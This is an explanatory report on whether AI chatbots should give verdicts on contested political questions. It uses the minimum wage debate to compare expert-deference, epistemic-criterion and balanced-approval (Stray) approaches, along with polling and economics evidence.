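# Would most people reject a language model's verdicts on contested political questions?

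## Contested questions and what it means for a model to settle one

A large language model is a computer program that produces text from patterns it learned in a very large body of writing. Companies offer these models to the public as chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude. People ask them contested questions, such as whether abortion should be legal or whether immigration lowers wages. A question is contested when large parts of a population hold opposing answers to it. A chatbot gives a verdict when it states one of those answers as correct.

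If a model's verdicts on contested political questions left most people dissatisfied, it would make a poor common source of truth, however accurate it was. The three competing views are that a model should give the best-supported answer, that it should give an answer both sides accept as fair, and that it should give up on a single answer for everyone.

### Where a default answer comes from

A company first trains a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This raw model has no settled opinions. New Atlas' *Mightier than the sword* said that the raw version of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model in 2023, could write more or less anything a human might. Such a model can produce a speech for a higher minimum wage as easily as one against. The company then tunes the model, using sample questions and good answers supplied by staff. Human raters also compare two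 replies to the same question and pick the better one, and further training pushes the model towards the sort of reply they prefer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that he was "most nervous about" the raters' bias.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public account of how the company wants its models to behave, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). OpenAI trains models to respect the Spec's boundaries, and developers who build products on the models, and then users, can adjust the models' behavior within them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old one and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. As he describes it, nobody outside OpenAI can alter the top level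 of rules, but users can explicitly override a lower level, and even an implicit signal can override the guidelines below that.

A model's default answer is the one it gives when the user has given no instruction about viewpoint. Default answers reflect choices that differ between companies. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on how language models handle politics, traces political answers to decisions at every stage, from the selection of training text to the standing instructions a company places before each conversation. According to the primer, Anthropic says it seeks political even-handedness and OpenAI mainly pursues objectivity, while Gemini has reportedly been far more reticent than its rivals about political figures and elections.

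### One example: the minimum wage

An argument about raising the US federal minimum wage involves at least three questions. Whether a raise would reduce the number of jobs is a factual question, about how things are. Whether higher pay for some workers is worth fewer jobs for others is a value question, about what matters. Whether the government should raise the minimum wage is a mixed question, because anyone who answers it relies on some answer to both of the others. Many political questions are mixed in this way.

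Pollsters usually ask only the mixed question, but Napolitan News Service's *Voters Disagree on Whether Minimum Wage Hike Reduces Jobs* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters, asked about the factual and value parts separately. On the facts, 42% thought that raising the minimum wage reduces the number of private-sector jobs, 34% thought it does not, and 25% were not sure. Among Republicans, 61% thought it reduces jobs and 23% thought it does not, compared with 26% and 44% among Democrats. On values, 44% prioritized a higher minimum wage and 43% prioritized more entry-level jobs.

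The policy is more popular than one would expect from those numbers. *Americans Have Broad Agreement on Economic Policy* (Yokley, 2026) reports strong support across party lines for a $15 minimum wage in Morning Consult polling. In another Morning Consult poll, which Thompson cites in Urban Milwaukee, 60% of Republicans favoured the same rise. Yet in Rasmussen Reports' *Minimum Wage Should Be at Least $12.50, Most Say* (2026), only 46% of adults chose $15 or more when asked what the minimum should be where they live, though 59% chose at least $12.50. So the same policy can appear widely supported or evenly contested depending on how the pollster words the question, and a model's verdict on whether to raise the minimum wage would meet less resistance than its verdict on how much to raise it.

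A question can be contested among the public even when the evidence settles it. The effect of minimum wages on jobs is not such a question, because specialists disagree about it too.

Economic theory does not settle whether a minimum wage reduces employment. *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century* (Dube and Lindner, 2024) sets out the standard argument that it does. Where many employers compete for workers, a minimum wage above the going rate leads firms to replace workers with machines and to raise prices, so they sell less and need fewer staff. But where employers have the power to hold wages down, a minimum wage can correct an existing distortion instead of creating one.

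Estimates of how the minimum wage affects employment depend on details of method. Economists often express the effect as an own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in wages. A value of −0.5 means that if a policy raises pay by 10%, employment falls by 5%. One common approach compares states that raised their minimum wage with states that did not, within a fixed window of years around each rise. Using this method, Dube and Lindner estimate an elasticity of −0.03 for restaurants, with a standard error of 0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero. An older method over a longer period gives −0.52, with a standard error of 0.35. The standard errors are large enough that the two estimates are compatible.

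Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, reanalyzed data from the same sources and period, kept the newer approach, and generally found significant job losses, larger in restaurants than overall. They attribute the earlier null results to a handful of choices. For example, an influential 2019 study co-authored by Dube and Lindner divided each state's employment by its current population, which tends to fall where minimum wages rise. If a state goes from 1,000 people and 600 jobs before an increase to 970 people and 588 jobs after it, it has lost twelve jobs. But the ratio of jobs to people has risen from 60% to 60.6%, so an economist who looked only at the ratio would record a gain.

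Economists disagree even about how to summarise the existing studies of the minimum wage. In *Myth or Measurement*, Neumark and Shirley (2021) called this disagreement less well known and more puzzling than the one among the studies themselves. They collected the research on the United States since the early 1990s, and most of it shows that raising the minimum wage lowers employment, according to UC Irvine's *Reopening the minimum wage debate* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss* reports a result that sounds like the opposite, from a review that Dube co-wrote. Both tallies could be correct, because a study that finds a small loss counts as a loss in one summary and as "little or no" loss in the other.

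A model that answered the factual question with a flat yes or no would therefore be claiming more than economists can agree on. Even if economists agreed on how many jobs would be lost, voters would still face the value question of how many lost jobs a given rise in pay is worth.

### What a model can reply

Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage. The possible replies fall into four kinds.

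| Kind of reply | What the model does | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | States one answer as correct | "Yes, because the extra pay for low earners outweighs the jobs it costs." |
| Balanced answer | Presents the case for each side and declares no winner | "Supporters stress higher pay for poor households; opponents stress lost first jobs; economists dispute how many." |
| One-sided answer, on request | Writes from the viewpoint of the side the user asked for | "A higher wage floor shuts the least experienced workers out of their first job." |
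| Refusal | Declines to discuss the matter | "I can't help with questions about political issues." |

Only a verdict settles a contested question. A one-sided answer may use stronger language, but the user knows they asked for only one side. A single reply can also combine kinds of answer, which is often sensible when a question involves both facts and value judgments. For example, a model can report what economists know about jobs as plainly as the evidence allows and still let the reader judge the trade-off.

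The other replies also have problems. A balanced answer creates false balance when the evidence strongly favours one side and the model presents both as equally supported. Someone also has to decide which sides to include. A reply that compares a $7.25 minimum wage with a $15 one leaves out people who want $20 and people who would abolish the minimum. Readers may still see a political lean even when the model doesn't pick a side.

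Refusing to answer isn't neutral either, because a company has to choose which topics its model refuses to discuss. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its rules that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* called this a major shift from the earlier practice of avoiding controversy.

### Why this differs from a newspaper taking a side

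Newspapers give verdicts on contested questions every day, and nobody expects the public to like all of them. Readers usually know which way a paper leans before they open it, and those who dislike its editorials can buy a different paper.

Chatbots operate on a different scale. According to the research firm Sacra, Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, said on 2 November 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* lists the counts available for other chatbots in October. Google reported 900 million monthly users for Gemini in May, though an independent estimate for that month was 662 million. Meta last reported a total for Meta AI in May 2025, after it had passed a billion monthly users. Claude had about 245 million users and Grok 117 million. The figures can't be meaningfully added up, because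 the companies count differently and many people use more than one chatbot, but they show that a handful of companies supply most of the answers.

Each company also gives much the same default to everyone. A publisher can run a conservative paper and a liberal one, but a change to the Model Spec reaches ChatGPT's users in Texas and Sweden at the same time. Two users may still get somewhat different replies to the same words, because under the October 2026 Spec, OpenAI's models should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what a person wants. Users don't always learn that a default has changed, whereas a newspaper has to change its line in print. *LLM Civic Discourse* notes that researchers who tracked models over time have found companies making unannounced changes to how they moderate politically sensitive topics.

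The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people across its international survey use chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call them their main source. Use was higher among people who are very left-wing (16%) or very right-wing (15%), who also tend to be more interested in news. These figures probably understate how often people ask chatbots about contested questions, since someone who asks about the minimum wage while writing an essay may not think of it as getting news.

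### The claim in three strengths

Doubts that a single model could satisfy everyone are about as old as ChatGPT. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, which New Atlas quotes in a version edited for clarity, Altman said that no two people would ever agree "that one single model is unbiased on every topic". He proposed giving users more control, within broad limits that society would agree on. He was making a prediction about a product he was helping to shape, and he was talking about bias rather than displeasure. A person can think a model is biased in her favour and still be happy with it.

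As a claim about displeasure, the idea comes in three versions, and they need different evidence:

- The single-verdict claim: whatever verdict a model gives on a contested question, most people dislike it.
- The many-verdicts claim: when a model gives verdicts on many contested questions, most people dislike at least one of them.
- The distrust claim: most people are so displeased by a model's verdicts that they stop trusting it or stop using it.

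The minimum wage poses a problem for the single-verdict claim. If a model stated that raising it reduces jobs, it would contradict the 34% of voters who think otherwise, while the opposite verdict would contradict 42%. Neither group is a majority, and neither side has one on the value question, where the figures are 43% and 44%. When a question has only two answers, at least one verdict must contradict no more than half the public. The claim could still hold if undecided people also resented a verdict, or if people disliked having a machine settle political questions even when they agreed with its verdict. Either is possible, but then disagreement with the verdict would not fully explain why people rejected it.

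The many-verdicts claim is much weaker, because it requires only one unwelcome answer per person. Someone who agrees with the model about job losses may disagree about whether the jobs matter more than the pay, and someone else may accept both answers but object to the one on abortion. Altman's remark is closest to this version. The claim could be true even if the public were fairly content, since people tolerate the occasional wrong-headed answer from newspapers, teachers and friends.

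The distrust claim matters most for a common source of truth, and it is the hardest to test. Trust is already low. The Reuters Institute found that 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots (44% of users and 17% of non-users). A survey showing that most people distrust a chatbot would therefore prove little unless it also showed that verdicts had lowered their trust. Leaving a chatbot is easier to observe, and people do try others. Grok's share of the chatbot app market rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in a year, according to Apptopia data reported by Fortune (2026), but those figures do not show how many of its new users came for its politics.

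## The view that a model should give the best-supported answer

Some writers think a model should give the answer the evidence best supports, however many people dislike it. If a user abandons a chatbot because it corrected him, they think that the mistake is his and that the company should not change the answer.

### Returning influence to experts

The philosopher Dan Williams made this claim in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", an essay of March 2026. He argues that social media shifted influence from experts and editors towards the public, and that language models are shifting it back. He calls the models a "technocratising force", a term that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces to the essay. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes his account of how populists gained from social media. Williams thinks viral fake news mattered less than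 the chance for voters to find views that elites had marginalised and to organise around them.

Williams expects models to lean towards expert opinion mainly because of how their makers earn money. The companies hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence to everybody, and a model that gave partisan or false answers would be a worse product and expose its maker to lawsuits and bad press. A social media company, by contrast, can earn more from a post that makes people angry than from one that informs them.

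He also thinks that models explain things better than experts do. The economist Noah Smith quotes him on this in an article that Asia Times republished. A model can explain the evidence to a parent who worries about vaccines and autism, and answer that parent's particular doubts, without getting tired or irritated. Human experts often sound condescending, and people resent it.

Williams calls the thesis highly speculative and says it draws largely on his own use of models, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian site that summarised the essay.

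He builds on *Pro-social media*, in which the journalist Dylan Matthews divides communication technologies into those that make people's pictures of the world more alike and those that make them less alike. The printing press made them less alike, partly because readers could compare texts side by side and see the contradictions. American network television made them more alike. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at the dinner hour showed a newscast from one of three networks, and with so few competitors, no network gained much by being different. Matthews groups language models with television because a model behaves much the same way for everyone until a user supplies some context.

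Matthews's main example is the killing of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent, Jonathan Ross, shot in her car in Minneapolis. People on X argued over whether she had been trying to run him over, and Elon Musk, who owns Grok, had drawn many conservatives to the argument. Some people asked Grok, which answered that she had not been trying to hit Ross and that he was not justified in using lethal force. Matthews says that Claude, GPT and Gemini give similar answers. Where the car was heading is a factual question, but whether the shooting was justified also depends on how much danger an officer ought to accept before firing, so agreement among the models is weaker evidence on that question.

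In a larger sample, the models agree less than Matthews's example suggests. Smith cites a study by Renault and colleagues of 1.67 million fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity in 2025. When both models rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and 13.6% of the time one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers queried directly, rather than through X, did about as well as the humans. Models have improved a good deal since, so these figures are a poor measure of how much models agree today, but they are still a reason not to assume that models converge.

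Convergence would not be enough anyway. Noah Smith warns that getting everyone to agree is a different task from getting them to believe what is correct. Matthews concedes that television news converged on an "inherently limited and slanted consensus". In 1961, for example, CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the American South. A few years later he could say the same things on air without trouble.

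### Shulman's AI advisers

The researcher Carl Shulman is more interested in correctness. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he argued that many hot-button questions have factual answers that are difficult or expensive to find. People feel strongly about these questions, so those with different biases reach different conclusions, and nobody pays for the work that would show who is right. Far more capable AI would make that work cheap. Shulman thinks that very good social science is possible and that an advanced society could have it, but he worries that societies will suppress it because some of the results will make powerful people, or most people, uncomfortable.

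He illustrates the benefits with COVID-19, which he follows from before the outbreak to the arguments over vaccines:

- Before 2020, specialists knew that pandemics recur and that coronaviruses were a leading danger. Shulman puts the eventual damage at more than $10 trillion, so that spending even $100 billion a year on prevention would have been worthwhile. Credible forecasts would have made the case hard to ignore.
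- When the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan, local officials had reason to play the matter down. An AI adviser could have told national leaders what an uncontrolled outbreak would cost them, and given the local official cover for reporting honestly.
- In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) botched its own test and kept others from testing. An adviser that the president trusted could have explained how the delay threatened his re-election, and which objections to overrule.
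- Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that paid for mass production of vaccines in advance, deserved at least ten times the money in Shulman's view. He thinks challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately expose volunteers to the virus, could have brought vaccines months earlier.
- Later, even a model built by conservatives would have told sceptical conservatives that refusing vaccines was killing their own side disproportionately.

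Shulman answers the complaint that the public would never listen by saying that most of this advice goes to people in power. Leaders want results, and they can have their allies build the adviser, or at least audit it. If the advice is public, a politician who follows it can deflect some of the blame when things go wrong, and one who ignores it looks worse. Shulman also suggests that not many voters need to care, because even 5% of them voting on the basis of honest assessments could have an enormous effect.

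Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also raised the concern that some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments nobody can run. Shulman replied that some people already forecast such things better than others, so forecasting them is a skill. Wiblin added that an opposition party may want a policy to fail. Shulman replied that sabotage helps a party only when voters blame the wrong people, and that better information would make this less common.

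His best guess is that people will largely converge on empirical truth "wherever it exists", though he sees how they might not. Few people would buy a service that openly promised to lie to them, but many might ask an AI to help them hold on to their religion or politics, and a government could use one to keep a whole population's beliefs in place.

The pandemic example favours this view partly because of hindsight, but also because nearly everyone wanted fewer deaths and shorter lockdowns, so the adviser only had to say how to achieve them. On the minimum wage, even a perfect forecast of job losses would not settle whether higher pay for other workers is worth those losses.

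### Popularity and truth

These arguments assume that a claim's popularity has no bearing on whether it is true, which few people would dispute. Vaccines would not cause autism even if most of the public came to think they did. The US government appeals to the same idea when it requires the models it buys to be "truth-seeking". A poll showing widespread anger at a model's verdict is therefore no evidence that the verdict is wrong.

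People still have to trust a common source, which Shulman considers a serious problem. He says that someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets a recommendation that happens to suit OpenAI has good reason to doubt it. He therefore wants much more work on ways for people to test an AI's honesty.

The premise also supports this view only on questions that have a true answer the model can know. Anyone who wants models to give the best-supported answer therefore has to say which questions have one.

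### Three criteria for an open question

Philosophers of education have argued about this for decades, because teachers face much the same choice. A teacher can teach a claim directively, aiming to persuade pupils that it is true or false, or nondirectively, leaving them to make up their own minds. In 2008 the philosopher Michael Hand published an influential article comparing three criteria for choosing between the two.

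Under the behavioural criterion, a question is open whenever people disagree about it. This is easy to apply but gives absurd results. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, points out that it would make whether the Holocaust happened a fit subject for classroom debate, since some people deny it. A model that followed this criterion would give a balanced answer to every contested question, creating false balance when the evidence strongly favoured one side.

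Under the political criterion, a moral question is settled if the shared values of a liberal democracy entail an answer, even if the public is divided. Those values include equality, so a model could say outright that women should have the vote, whatever a minority thinks. Hand rejects the criterion. He argues that the line between public and private values determines what the state may enforce, whereas a teacher only gives advice. He also sees no good reason to promote whatever morality a society happens to favour. Anders and Shudak (2016), in *Criteria for Controversy*, give the example of divorce, which American public values once condemned and now permit, after a period of real dispute. A model that applied the criterion throughout would have reversed its verdict because public opinion had changed.

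Hand defends the epistemic criterion, which he takes from Robert Dearden. Under this criterion, a question is open when "contrary views can be held without those views being contrary to reason". Whether people agree on a question does not by itself determine whether it is open.

The minimum wage looks like this under each of them:

| Criterion | Does a rise reduce jobs? | Is higher pay worth fewer jobs? | Should the government raise it? |
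|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Open: 42% of voters say yes, 34% no | Open: 44% to 43% | Depends on the amount and the wording |
| Political | Not applicable, since the question is not a moral one | Open: democratic values set no exchange rate between pay and jobs | Open, for the same reason |
| Epistemic | Open: economists disagree, with arguments on each side | Open: informed people can weigh the two differently | Open, because it depends on both |

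The criteria mostly give the same answer here, but for different reasons, so their answers could differ if circumstances changed. If economists agreed on one way of measuring employment and it gave a clear result, the factual question would be settled under the epistemic criterion even if voters stayed divided. Some narrower questions are already settled. For example, it is a matter of arithmetic that dividing a state's jobs by its current population can hide a loss of jobs, so a model can say so without hedging.

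Other narrow questions are as open as the broad one. One is whether job losses cancel out the whole benefit of a minimum-wage rise, so that restaurant workers as a group earn no more than before. That would require an own-wage elasticity of about −1. Dube and Lindner's estimate from the newer method, −0.03, is more than six standard errors from −1, while the estimate from the older method, −0.52, is less than one and a half standard errors from it. Only someone who trusts the newer method can therefore rule out a complete loss of the benefit.

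### Who decides what is reasonable?

The epistemic criterion naturally suits the view that a model should give the best-supported answer. Its critics have mostly objected that somebody has to judge which opinions are contrary to reason. Dearden himself worried that serious people can disagree over whether a matter is controversial at all, with one side regarding it as known and the other as open. David Archard argued that people can sincerely and endlessly dispute whether a reason is good or bad. Hand replied that conscientious people have agreed on important questions in most areas of life, including many questions about which moral reasons are good.

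Bertucio finds that reply too optimistic. He argues that without shared moral standards, calling an opinion unreasonable only expresses a preference, and the criterion becomes whatever most educators, or the loudest ones, believe. He mentions teachers in one American study who wanted to treat same-sex marriage as a settled question and compared opposition to it with racism. Opponents naturally saw this as part of the dispute. For a language model, a company's staff and the raters it hires would make such decisions.

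His objection is much stronger for moral questions than for empirical ones, which he grants are comparatively unproblematic. Anders and Shudak offer a test that seems well suited to empirical questions. They count a question as controversial if the authoritative experts in the relevant fields cannot agree, which an outsider can check without judging the evidence. By this test, the effect of the minimum wage on jobs is an open question, and the link between vaccines and autism is a closed one. The test doesn't help decide whether higher pay is worth fewer jobs, because nobody can say who the authoritative experts on that would be.

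Critics have also questioned the reasons for following the epistemic criterion. Hand argued that if teachers stay neutral on everything people dispute, pupils will conclude that consensus, rather than evidence, justifies belief. Warnick and Smith replied that pupils need not conclude this, just as a class understands that it has to find the answer when a mathematics teacher sets a problem and withholds the solution. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, accepts this reply and adds another objection. Hand thought that a teacher would have to use non-rational means to instil a belief that people may reasonably reject. Tillson says that if the evidence makes a belief reasonable, a teacher can bring someone to it by presenting the evidence.

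Tillson then defends the criterion more narrowly, for what he calls momentous propositions, where being wrong does serious damage. His example is a heavy smoker who gets lung cancer and learns only then that smoking causes it. When the smoker asks why nobody told him, the doctor replies that the smoker never asked. Most people would think the doctor had done something wrong.

Tillson's defence applies to chatbots better than Hand's does. Hand's depends on what schools are for, and a chatbot's adult users are not its pupils. Tillson's depends on the harm of a false belief, which is the same wherever someone picks it up. But it covers fewer political questions than one might expect. One vote seldom decides anything, so a voter's mistaken belief about the minimum wage will rarely harm that voter, though it does damage when millions share it.

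Warnick and Smith propose a compromise called soft-directive teaching, in which the teacher states the most reasonable position, gives the reasons for it, and asks the class to think about why it might be wrong. A model can easily do the same, and this is probably the most attractive way to deliver a verdict, though the model is still delivering one. Tillson worries that sustained advocacy persuades people whatever the teacher intends, and he would judge teaching more by what teachers do than by what they intend. That is surely the right way to judge a model, because its intentions, if it has any, are hard to establish.

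Hand has not given way. In *Revisited* (2026) he surveyed the objections of the intervening years and defended the criterion again.

### Verdicts on value questions

So far, this report has treated value questions as open because informed people disagree about them. Someone could object that informed people disagreed about slavery too, and that one side was right. Moral realists think there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone believes. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism.

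If the realists are right, a model could in principle report moral truths. But philosophers disagree about whether people should accept moral views on anyone's word, including a model's. Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), describes a woman who wonders whether eating meat is wrong, asks a reliable friend, and believes the answer. Even if the friend is right, Hills argues, the woman lacks moral understanding, because she cannot explain why eating meat is wrong or work out what follows for other cases. Similarly, a user who learned from a model that higher pay was worth the lost jobs would not know how many lost jobs would be too many.

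David Enoch defends such deference in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He imagines a man who repeatedly supports his country's wars and later realises they were unjust, while a friend judges them correctly from the start. Enoch argues that the man should defer to the friend when the next war comes, because acting on his own poor judgement risks seriously wronging other people.

A model can meet part of Hills's objection by giving its reasons. Enoch's argument is harder to extend to models, because it depends on a track record. The man in Enoch's example trusts his friend because he has come round to the friend's opinion each time. People can check a model's forecasts against what happened, but they can check its moral verdicts only against moral judgements, which are what people disagree about on contested questions. A user who thinks a model has always been right about morality might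 therefore have learned only that it agrees with her.

If there are no moral truths, a model has no correct answer to give on a pure value question, and its verdict would only add one more preference to the debate. It could still help a user, for example by showing her that two of her opinions conflict or how a policy would affect the things she cares about. On an intermediate view, moral truth depends on what a community accepts. Anyone who holds this view has to give up the premise that popularity is no test of truth, at least about morals, and therefore much of the case for ignoring public displeasure.

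### The burdens of judgment

The political philosopher John Rawls explained how people can disagree permanently without anybody being stupid, selfish or misinformed. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he listed what he called the burdens of judgment, the ordinary difficulties of reasoning about hard questions. The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter may weigh them differently. Concepts are vague in borderline cases. And people's different life experiences shape their judgments.

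All of these apply to the minimum wage. Economists get different results from the same sources of data. Voters who care about both pay and jobs disagree about which matters more. The term "entry-level job" has no sharp boundary. A woman who got her start in a badly paid job and a man who tried to raise children on one may reasonably draw different lessons.

Rawls did not infer that such questions have no right answer, so a model's best-supported answer to one of them might be true. But the model could not fairly treat people who rejected that answer as unreasonable, and a company could not dismiss their complaints on that ground. The burdens of judgment also affect some factual questions, so a rule of giving verdicts on facts but not on values would fail to separate the questions on which people can reasonably disagree from the rest.

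Philosophers disagree about how much restraint follows. Rawls asked how a state may justify using its power over people who disagree. His followers in education, known as public reason liberals, would have schools teach only what politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, argues that the reasons behind their position support teaching by the evidence without that limit, and that the limit leads to absurd results unless its defenders undermine it. Whoever is right about schools, the case for restraint is weaker for chatbots, because a company cannot force anyone to use its model or believe it.

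### Experts who err, and experts who lean

Readers on the right have a more direct complaint, which is that educated professionals write a disproportionate share of the text that models learn from and tend to be economically left-wing and culturally liberal. Page (2026), who is optimistic about AI and expertise, calls the concern fair in *Power to the laypeople!* and adds that human feedback and safety rules during tuning can shift a model's politics further. Experts are also sometimes wrong. According to Hvylya, Williams grants that expert opinion is often biased and mistaken, and that relying on models may reduce the diversity of views.

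Shulman's pandemic story includes many expert failures. The CDC was the official authority on testing, and many people who doubted that vaccines could come quickly were reasoning from how long past trials had taken. A model that reported official opinion in early 2020 would have repeated some of the errors that Shulman's advisers would have corrected. His view therefore differs from Williams's more than it first appears. Outsiders can check whether a model accurately reports what experts think, but such a model repeats the experts' mistakes. A model that weighs the evidence itself may correct those mistakes, but users then have to trust it over the experts.

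Defenders first reply that models should be compared with what people would otherwise read, which for many is social media. Roper finds this appealing but not decisive, since the gatekeepers are now technology companies with, he thinks, no interest in speaking truth to power. Page replies differently, arguing that models also make it easier to detect when experts are wrong. In 2020 the French scientist Didier Raoult promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for COVID-19 and met criticism by pointing to his credentials. One of his early studies excluded several patients who had done badly from the final analysis, and another had no control group. Few laypeople could have discovered this themselves at the time. Now anyone can ask a chatbot whether to take the drug, and when Page did, he got a clear answer in plain English.

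Grok provides the best evidence against a crude version of the bias complaint, which holds that a model's lean comes from its owner's opinions. Musk has worked hard to make Grok less "woke", but Renault and colleagues found that it corrected Republican posts more often than Democratic ones. Smith concludes that companies have difficulty giving models their own politics. The lean could still come from the training text, because Grok and its rivals learned from very similar material and would share its errors. The finding also does not show that Republicans post more falsehoods, though they may.

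Researchers can test a model for political lean on factual questions by having it forecast the effects of policies that each party favours and checking whether its errors run in one direction. On value questions, no outcome would expose a lean, and experts have no special standing. Grundmann, in *We can't trust experts, but we can't live without them*, says that scientists lack both the authority and the competence to answer the question "what should we do?", because their facts do not imply any particular action. If economists lean left, that is a reason to check their estimates of job losses carefully. But even if they had no lean, their preference for higher pay over more jobs would carry no more authority than anyone else's.

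## The view that a model should give an answer both sides accept as fair

No expert can tell a voter how many lost jobs a given rise in pay is worth, so a model needs another standard for such questions. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, proposed leaving the judgement to the people who disagree. He thinks a model's default answer to a controversial question should be the one that as many people as possible on each side would call a fair account of their view, with the same percentage of each side saying so. He calls this maximum equal approval and describes it as a way to quantify Wikipedia's neutrality policy.

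Stray's proposal depends on asking people whether a reply fairly represents their view alongside others, rather than whether it is the reply they want. A supporter of a $15 minimum wage might prefer a reply that argued only for $15, but still say that a balanced one had presented her case well.

Stray rejects two simpler standards. One is that a model should never change anyone's political opinions. A company could train a model until talking to it didn't change how people meant to vote. But the training would penalise good reasons for changing one's mind along with bad ones, so the model would learn to hide strong arguments, or even to lie.

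Stray objects to the idea that a model should be objective and just present the facts, because true statements can mislead. For example, a model could report the older estimate of restaurant job losses and leave out the newer one, which is close to zero, without saying anything false. An instruction to present the facts doesn't specify which facts matter most.

### How the rule picks an answer

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) defined the proposal formally in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. When two groups take opposing sides on an issue, each possible answer *y* has an approval score from each group, *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*). In their survey, people said how far they agreed with statements such as "I approve of this AI response", and the researchers converted the replies to numbers, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree" in steps of 0.25. A group's score is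 its average, so a group split evenly between "agree" and the midpoint would score 0.625.

An answer is on the Pareto frontier if every answer that does better with one side does worse with the other. The rule is to choose the frontier answer with the smallest gap between the sides, |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|.

Here is how that might work for four replies to the question of whether to raise the minimum wage. The scores are invented.

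| Reply | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues only for the rise | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Argues only against it | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Balanced answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | Yes |
| Refusal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | No |

The rule selects the balanced answer. The refusal is just as even, but both sides prefer the balanced answer, so the refusal is not on the frontier. Without the frontier requirement, the two would tie, and the rule would rank a reply that both sides hated equally above one that scored 0.8 and 0.7.

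Without the balanced answer, though, the refusal would have come out best. Each one-sided reply does worse than the refusal with one of the sides, so the refusal would be on the frontier, with a gap of zero. A company that tested only a few poor replies could therefore conclude that refusing to answer was the neutral choice.

In theory there is always a single best answer. Stray and colleagues assume that small changes of wording can shift approval slightly either way, which would make the frontier a continuous curve. They also assume that each side likes some answers more than the other side does. Along the curve, one side's approval rises as the other's falls, so the two scores are equal at exactly one point. Other sensible measures of balance, such as the ratio of the scores or the lower of the two, give the same point.

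A limited set of real answers may not include an exact tie, and the measures can then disagree. Suppose the only two answers score (0.9, 0.55) and (0.5, 0.6). The second has the smaller gap, but choosing it lowers the first side's score by 0.4 and raises the other's by only 0.05. Choosing the answer whose lower score is highest would favour the first, which seems more sensible. Stray and colleagues found that the choice of measure made little difference to their results.

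No company could survey people about every answer its model gives. Stray suggests training a model to predict what each side would say, much as companies already train models to predict which of two replies a human rater would prefer.

### Why equal approval?

Stray and colleagues draw on three philosophers. John Stuart Mill argued that people should hear opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form", which is a reason to include both sides and present each one well. Jürgen Habermas thought citizens should take part in political discussion as equals. Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), argued that people should choose the principles of a just society as if behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in it. Someone who did not know whether she would own a restaurant or wait tables in one would have no reason to want a model that favoured owners.

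These ideas support treating the sides alike, but they don't show that a model should seek equal approval from them. Mill wanted people to hear the best case against them whether or not they liked it. Stray and colleagues agree that a model should give the strongest arguments, but "strongest" cannot just mean "most persuasive", because manipulation also persuades. They know of no widely accepted test that separates fair persuasion from manipulation, so they rely on people to object when a reply makes a weak case for their own side or a misleading one for the other.

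The more practical argument comes from mediation. Stray and colleagues argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides. Stray quotes a mediator who distinguishes being impartial, which means favouring nobody, from being "multi-partial", which means "I favor everyone equally". She says that favouring one party could make the conflict worse. Similarly, people who think a chatbot is working for their opponents will probably look for another, and the two sides will end up with different sources. But Stray and colleagues acknowledge that mediators with close ties to one side sometimes succeed, so an openly partisan model might conceivably earn broad trust too.

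Stray bases the fairness of his rule on "the equal dignity of the people who hold" the opinions, so the two sides don't need equally good arguments. He adds a practical reason from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that factions in a democracy have incompatible goals and should treat one another as adversaries rather than enemies. Stray warns that a democracy that shuts people out because their views are repugnant risks collapsing into brute power politics.

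Equal dignity is a good reason to hear people out but a weaker reason to withhold a verdict, because one can respect a person and still tell him he is wrong. A doctor does not show a smoker more respect by keeping quiet about lung cancer. Stray's argument is much stronger on value questions, where the model may have no error to correct.

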